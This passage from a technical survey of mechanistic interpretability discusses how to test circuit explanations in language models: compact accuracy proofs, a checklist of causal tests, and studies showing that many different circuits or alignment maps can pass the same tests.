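Here p is the probability of the new, false answer, so 1 means the model is certain of it. Removing the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights ignore reduced every score to below 0.001. The edits seem to work by sending a difference in the activations that normally has no effect down a new route to the output. That route need not be related to how the model originally recalled the fact.

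To show that an edit is convincing, researchers therefore need to compare it with an edit of the same size in a layer that is irrelevant according to the proposed account. If both work equally well, their success is weak evidence of where the algorithm is. It also helps if the researchers derive the edit from what the weights read and write, as Bushnaq and colleagues did with their emoticon edit, instead of training it to give the desired output. Researchers should also check how the edit affects related facts. Makelov and colleagues cite studies in which changing one fact often failed to change others that follow from it, so the edit had changed one answer rather than the model's knowledge.

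### Proving a bound on accuracy

A proof can cover inputs that nobody has tried. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used explanations of how small transformers work to prove lower bounds on their accuracy. The models have one layer, with a single attention head and no MLP, and output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Gross and colleagues trained 151 of them, with an average accuracy of 99.92 per cent.

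The QK circuit gives each number about 3.44 times as much attention as the next number down, and the OV circuit copies whatever the head attends to. To see how this shortens a proof, suppose a head did exactly that and nothing else affected the output. If 40 is the largest number and appears once, the hardest case is 40, 39, 39, 39. The head gives 40 a share of 3.44/6.44, or 53 per cent, and the three 39s together get 47 per cent, so the model outputs 40. No other number could get a larger combined share than the three 39s, so this one calculation covers all 256,000 inputs in which 40 is the largest number and appears once.

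A real head only approximates this, so the proof has to assume that anything the account leaves out does as much harm as possible. Gross and colleagues compared proofs that use different amounts of understanding:

| Method of proof | Operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
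| Also group small numbers and assume the worst of each group | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without using which parts vary little | 2 million | 34.9% |

The 34-million-operation proof relies on splitting the model into a QK circuit, an OV circuit and a direct path. With this structure, if the model is right on certain simple inputs, it must also be right on mixtures of them. The shorter proofs also use the fact that attention depends mainly on the size of the number attended to.

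The last two rows show how a better account can tighten the bound without making the proof longer. Suppose one part of the model adds 5 to a score for one number and 0 for another, while a second part subtracts 5 and 0, so the total is zero for both numbers. Taking the worst case of each part separately gives −5, which no input can produce. If, according to the account, the second part depends almost entirely on the same number as the first, the proof can combine the two parts before taking the worst case, and the bound becomes zero.

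Some proofs treat the QK table as a single rank-one piece. Among proofs of the same kind, the proven accuracy also tended to be higher for models whose tables were closer to rank one. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for judging accounts found by any method, because this test favors accounts that are both accurate and simple. Proof length has to count because running the model on every input gives the best bound without any understanding of how the model works.

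The method doesn't scale because small errors accumulate. Suppose a calculation has ten steps and each can be wrong by 10 per cent. If the errors are unrelated, the total is typically off by about 32 per cent, but if they all push in the same direction, it can be off by as much as 159 per cent, and a proof has to cover that case. Gross and colleagues ran into this problem even with one layer. When they approximated the separate matrices behind the QK table, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the bound useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in practice, and suggest settling for estimates of typical behaviour instead of guarantees. They also had no short proof for the OV circuit, because they didn't understand how its matrices copy 64 numbers through 32 dimensions.

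For language models, the right answer is also hard to define. "The largest of four numbers" is easy to specify, but nobody has a formal definition of the correct next word.

### A checklist for each claim

Each claim in the table also needs the tests in the rows before it.

| Claim | Tests | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Importance: this head matters | Ablate it with at least two replacement values, with later components frozen and then free | No effect in any version |
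| Role: it carries out this step | Swap its variable on inputs where rival roles predict different answers. Compare any learned direction with the whole activation. Use causal scrubbing if the account is small enough | The answer matches a rival's prediction, or changes when something supposedly irrelevant does |
| Weights: these weights are why | Read the QK and OV circuits, predict the effect of an edit, and make the same size of edit elsewhere | The prediction fails, or the edit works equally well in the wrong place |
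| Generality: it holds on all inputs | State the domain, examine the worst cases as well as the average, and prove a bound if the model is small enough | One input in the domain where the account and the model disagree |

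## Why several maps can pass the same tests

More than one map can pass every test in the checklist. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that passes a given set of tests. The term comes from statistics. If y = abx, no amount of data on x and y can determine a and b separately, because a = 2 and b = 3 fit exactly as well as a = 1 and b = 6.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* applies this idea to interpretability. It counts two explanations as incompatible only if they explain the same behaviour in the same kind of terms. A more detailed and a less detailed description of one algorithm, such as the clock and the broader account that covers both clock and pizza, are not rivals in this sense. Identifiability can fail in three ways:

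- different algorithms fit the same network
- one algorithm fits in different places in the network
- different circuits reproduce the same output

### Counting every explanation of a tiny network

The same paper describes networks small enough that the researchers could try every explanation. One network computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and has two hidden layers of three neurons each. The researchers looked for explanations in two ways.

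Starting from circuits, they tried every possible subset of the neurons and connections, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then listed every consistent way to label a circuit's neurons as logic gates. A simple example shows why there can be more than one:

| Inputs | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron's activation | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

This neuron computes OR if activations above 0.5 count as true, and AND if only those above 1.5 do. The choice also affects which labels fit later neurons. The 85 circuits had 45,543 labellings in total, an average of about 536 each.

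The researchers first wrote down two algorithms that build XOR from simpler gates, then searched for groups of neurons that could hold the intermediate values. They found 159 alignment maps with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm. So the tests did not determine which algorithm the network used or where in the network it was.

The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of alignment maps from 8 to 3,700. A larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had at least 3,209 valid circuits, counting only the variation in its last few layers.

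XOR has only four different inputs, so a test has few chances to separate two explanations. Networks trained to compute several gates at once had fewer explanations that passed, at least up to four gates. A language model performs far more than four tasks, which may reduce the number of competing explanations, but it also has far more components to build them from. The counts for small networks don't show which effect is stronger.

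### When the alignment map does the work

Those alignment maps assigned each variable to a plain group of neurons. DAS allows more freedom by rotating a layer's activations before the swap and back afterwards. A rotation is linear, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows non-linear maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be any invertible function, any algorithm for a task can match any network that does the task.

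A network can pass an interchange test for a + b even if it adds a, b and c without ever computing a + b separately. If its activations at some layer are different for every input, a complicated enough map can send each activation vector to two coordinates, a + b and c. For the input 1, 2, 3, these are 3 and 3. Replacing the first coordinate with its value from the input 4, 5, 7 gives 9 and 3, and the map back can send this pair to any activation vector that makes the later layers output 12. The network passes the test only because the map computed a + b.

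The proof needs five assumptions. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts are. No layer may lose information about the input, and every output must be reachable from every layer. The network must have room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, and it must already perform the task. Sutter and colleagues argue that these assumptions are reasonable for language models, though some can fail.

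The theorem doesn't establish whether such a map can be found in practice, so the researchers trained small invertible neural networks to serve as maps. For the indirect-object task, they tested an algorithm whose one variable records whether the giver's name comes first or second at the start of the sentence. These non-linear maps reached 100 per cent interchange accuracy even on Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task.

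On another task, a small network had to determine whether two pairs of items both matched or both differed. Linear maps worked worse in the last layer than in earlier ones, which seemed to show where the network held the two comparisons. Non-linear maps worked almost perfectly in every layer, so they gave no such evidence about location.

The theorem does not apply when maps must be linear, and the experimental results for linear maps were also more encouraging. In Pythia-410M, a linear map came close to perfect accuracy only once the model was fully trained, and its accuracy roughly followed the model's. However, the map was sometimes more accurate than the model, so even a linear map can supply part of the answer.

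There is also good reason to prefer linear maps in a transformer, because heads and neurons read the residual stream through matrices. A variable that only a deep non-linear function can extract is of little direct use to the next head. But allowing only linear maps would miss variables that a model stores non-linearly, and it doesn't guarantee a unique answer. The XOR network had 159 maps, none of them learned, and Makelov and colleagues found an effective direction in an MLP with random weights.

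For any learned map, it is worth repeating the search on the same model with random weights and testing the map on new material. Sutter and colleagues found that a map that did well on new sentences with familiar names had low accuracy on names it had not been trained on.

### Phantom specialisation

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can run the same search many times. Bayat Makou and colleagues did this while varying how common the tokens were, which shouldn't affect the algorithm. Each prompt contains five random tokens, a target, ten more random tokens and then the first five again, and the model has to repeat the target. They drew the tokens from one of four frequency bands or from a mixture, and ran ACDC three times for each of these five conditions on each of five Pythia models, producing 75 circuits.

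At first the circuits looked specialised. In every model, circuits from the same band shared slightly more connections than circuits from different bands (38.5 against 36.6 per cent in Pythia-1.4B). In that model, circuits from the two rarer bands got 92.1 per cent of prompts from the two more common bands right, but circuits from the more common bands got only 71.7 per cent of prompts from the rarer bands right.

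The researchers then separated the connections found in all five conditions from those found in only one. In Pythia-1.4B, adding one band's own connections to the shared ones raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on that band and by 73.3 points on the others. Connections specialised for rare tokens shouldn't help nearly as much with common tokens. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this pattern phantom specialisation. Only 1 to 2 per cent of the single-condition connections appeared in all three runs, so most of them are probably accidents of the search. When a model has several workable routes, ACDC may keep one and drop the others because of tiny differences in the data.

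The usual way of scoring circuits hides this because it keeps all the outgoing connections of a circuit's components. In Pythia-1.4B, the connections common to all conditions had an accuracy of about 97 per cent by that score, which would suggest that they were almost the whole mechanism. At edge level, with every other connection ablated, their accuracy was only about 12 per cent.

Failing to find specialisation is informative only if the method can detect it when it exists. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on a task with two rules, with a token at the start of the prompt indicating which to use. Under one rule the model copies a token from the prompt, and under the other it answers from a memorised table. In six of the models, separate ablations confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and that using the table depended on MLPs. Circuits for different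 rules shared 21 per cent of their connections, compared with 79 per cent for circuits for the same rule, and connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

This control shows that the method can detect a large difference. The method could still miss smaller ones, because it treats each connection as a single unit, regardless of which signals pass along it or at which position. Name mover 9.9 could therefore receive different signals in different prompt families, as Franco and colleagues found. A smaller study of subject-verb agreement also found that differing circuits transferred well between bands, though its circuits for rare tokens were not consistently larger.

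### Two circuits with almost nothing in common

The 75 circuits differed by accident, but in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) deliberately sought different circuits by penalising each search for reusing connections from a circuit it had already found. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, they found two circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 connections that shared only 96. Two random sets of those sizes would share about 46. With all other connections set to zero, each circuit scored the right name above the wrong one every time. After 20 searches, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit.

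A stricter test leaves less room for alternative circuits than one that only requires a circuit to prefer the right one of two names. Chen and colleagues used a different search method and found that, among circuits trained only to give the right answer, the least similar pair shared 6 per cent of their connections. Among circuits trained to match all of the model's predictions, the least similar pair shared 34 per cent.

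The 11 common connections were over 90 per cent accurate on their own. Chen and colleagues reduced them to three, which run from the input to the first MLP, from there to the values of head 10.7, and from that head to the output. This circuit was right 86.7 per cent of the time.

Setting the rest of the model to zero probably created an algorithm that the full model doesn't use. Head 10.7 is a negative name mover, so in the full model it works against the right answer. With nothing feeding its queries and keys, it has to attend equally to every position. "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, so the head lowers the score of "John" more, which leaves "Mary" with the higher score.

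Chen and colleagues also asked whether every good circuit needs these three connections. Searches that excluded the connections failed on the whole task but succeeded when run separately on sentences that begin "Mary and John" and those that begin "John and Mary". This is only weak evidence that the model has another way to do the task, because the answer is always in the same place within each group. A circuit can therefore succeed by always choosing the first name, or always the second, without detecting which name occurs twice.

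### A theorem about crowded boxes

Chen and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why circuits with little overlap should exist. They ignore normalisation and assume that the connections' effects on the logits add up. If circuits are then sorted into boxes by their total effect, and there are more circuits than boxes, at least two must share a box and so have nearly the same effect.

Suppose a model has 20 connections, each of which changes the same logit by at most 1, and a circuit uses 10 of them. There are 184,756 such circuits. Each circuit's total effect lies between −10 and 10, so rounding to the nearest 0.1 leaves 201 possible values. At least 920 circuits must therefore share the same rounded effect. A further counting step shows that if enough circuits share a rounded effect, two of them must have few connections in common.

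These two circuits agree with each other, but both could disagree with the model. The theorem rules this out by assuming that the model's top token leads by a clear margin and that each circuit's logits stay within half that margin of the model's. The counting argument does not prove that the logits are this close.

Each added logit or prompt also multiplies the number of boxes. Matching three numbers in the example above instead of one would take 8.1 million boxes, far more than there are circuits, and the guarantee would no longer hold. The proof counts each head or MLP as one connection, so GPT-2 small has 156. With 201 boxes for each number, matching two logits on each of ten prompts would take more boxes than there are circuits of any one size. The theorem makes low-overlap circuits plausible, but the searches are much better evidence that they exist.

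### Testing all 4,096 subsets

If a group of neurons is small enough, researchers can test every subset instead of using a search method. The interpretability company Goodfire showed that removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked how many neurons such a change needs. Yavuz chose groups of 12 neurons in three smaller models and tested all 4,096 subsets of each group.

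The questions took two steps, such as going from *The Lion King* to Simba and then from Simba to Scar. Yavuz replaced the 12 neurons' activations with those from a question whose answer was the middle step. This made the models favour the middle step in 28 of 32 cases, while doing the same to 12 random neurons never did. Fewer neurons were usually enough. For the *Lion King* question in Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest set that worked had four neurons.

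In 17 of the 28 cases, either of two non-overlapping sets of neurons could change the answer. This happened more often when the model had been less sure of its original answer, though Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after looking at some of the results. The two sets need not be separate mechanisms, because the neurons' effects were close to additive. If each of the 12 neurons lowered the right answer's lead by 1.1 and that lead was 4, any four of them would change the answer, giving 495 possible sets that all work by reducing the same lead.

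Another experiment found a group of neurons that passed the usual checks but held nothing specific to the question. Setting these 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B to zero reduced the model's preference for the right capital city by 27 per cent. Zeroing random neurons had no such effect, and the result carried over to new questions. But giving the 12 neurons the values they had on questions about other capitals changed almost nothing. They seem to supply a nearly constant signal that the model needs whatever the country is. Swapping in values from other questions is therefore a better test of what neurons hold than comparing the effects of zeroing them and zeroing random neurons.

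### When the analyst's choices change the answer

Researchers also make many choices before a search begins. Mahale's *Explanation Multiplicity* (August 2026) varied seven of them for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, including the search objective, the type of ablation and the metric. Every option came from a published implementation. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program then summarized each circuit's size and most important layers in a short statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act.

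Two combinations chosen at random led to different statements 73.2 per cent of the time. The most common statement (41.1 per cent of the total) described a widely distributed circuit in the early layers, and the next (28.5 per cent) described a sparse circuit in the late layers. The choice of metric mattered more than any other, but 59.4 per cent of pairs with the same metric still led to different statements.

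Circuit size explains much of the disagreement. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and ignored the part of the statement about size, 27.1 per cent of pairs disagreed, compared with 38.2 per cent for random circuits. So the searches find something real, but the layers they identify still depend on choices that competent researchers could make differently.

The circuits in the Pythia study were versions of one mechanism, but Mahale argues that these circuits aren't interchangeable, because they don't succeed on the same prompts. Their agreement on which prompts they succeeded was barely above chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.015, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

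That figure is less decisive than it looks because a third of the circuits had only ten connections, and the smallest circuits were right about 51 per cent of the time, which is close to guessing. Circuits that can't do the task wouldn't be expected to agree. But kappa stayed below 0.05 for larger and more accurate circuits, which is better evidence that they fail on different prompts.

The same may be true of the Pythia circuits. In the four larger models, Bayat Makou and colleagues found that pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 78 to 93 per cent of prompts. Circuits with average accuracies of 88 to 96 per cent, like theirs, would match this way on about 79 to 92 per cent of prompts by chance. Their circuits succeed at similar rates on each frequency band, but neither study shows that its circuits make the same mistakes.

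### Which reply deals with which failure

Preferring the **shortest description** mainly helps choose between algorithms. It also counts against elaborate alignment maps, provided the map's own length is included. But Sutter and colleagues point out that there is no principled way to weigh a map's complexity against its accuracy. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* also questions whether one extra neuron is a good enough reason to reject a completely different explanation. Brevity is a poor guide to circuits, too. The three-connection circuit for GPT-2 small is extremely short, but it is probably not how the model does the task.

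VPD requires an account to be robust to every ablation, which rules out some incomplete circuits that give the right output. Suppose two routes each add 3 to the logit of the right name. A circuit with either route alone gives the right answer, but restoring the other raises the logit from 3 to 6, so a complete account has to include both. If the model instead uses whichever contribution is larger, restoring the second route leaves the logit at 3, and an account with either route alone passes. In practice, VPD also finds noticeably different subcomponents when it starts from different random values.

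**Tying claims to weights** helps rule out rival algorithms and rival locations, because the QK and OV circuits at the claimed location must contain the entries that the algorithm requires. Bayat Makou and colleagues checked this for their copying task. Heads with the attention pattern expected of induction heads had stronger K-composition with earlier previous-token heads than other heads in the same layers did. There is no reason to expect this in a model with random weights, even if a learned map performs well on it. But two heads can both have suitable weights, so this check doesn't show which one the model uses.

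Keeping only the **shared core of repeated runs** removes differences caused by noise in the search. Requiring a connection to appear every time is too strict, since in Pythia-1.4B the connections found in all five conditions kept only 14 per cent of the full circuits' accuracy. Connections found in at least three conditions recovered at least 99 per cent of the shortfall in every model above 70 million weights. However, repeated runs of one method can share its biases, and a stable set of connections can still fit several algorithms.

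The remaining option is to **accept an equivalence class**, a set of explanations that are equally good for some purpose. This can cover all three failures, as long as the purpose is clear. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Any circuit in the class may be enough to predict a model's answers, but removing a behaviour requires finding every route that produces it. A general claim about the model should be true of every member of the class. "The early layers do it" fails that standard in Mahale's study. The claim that Pythia copies tokens through previous-token heads and induction heads comes much closer to meeting it, because most of those heads appear in the circuits for every frequency band.
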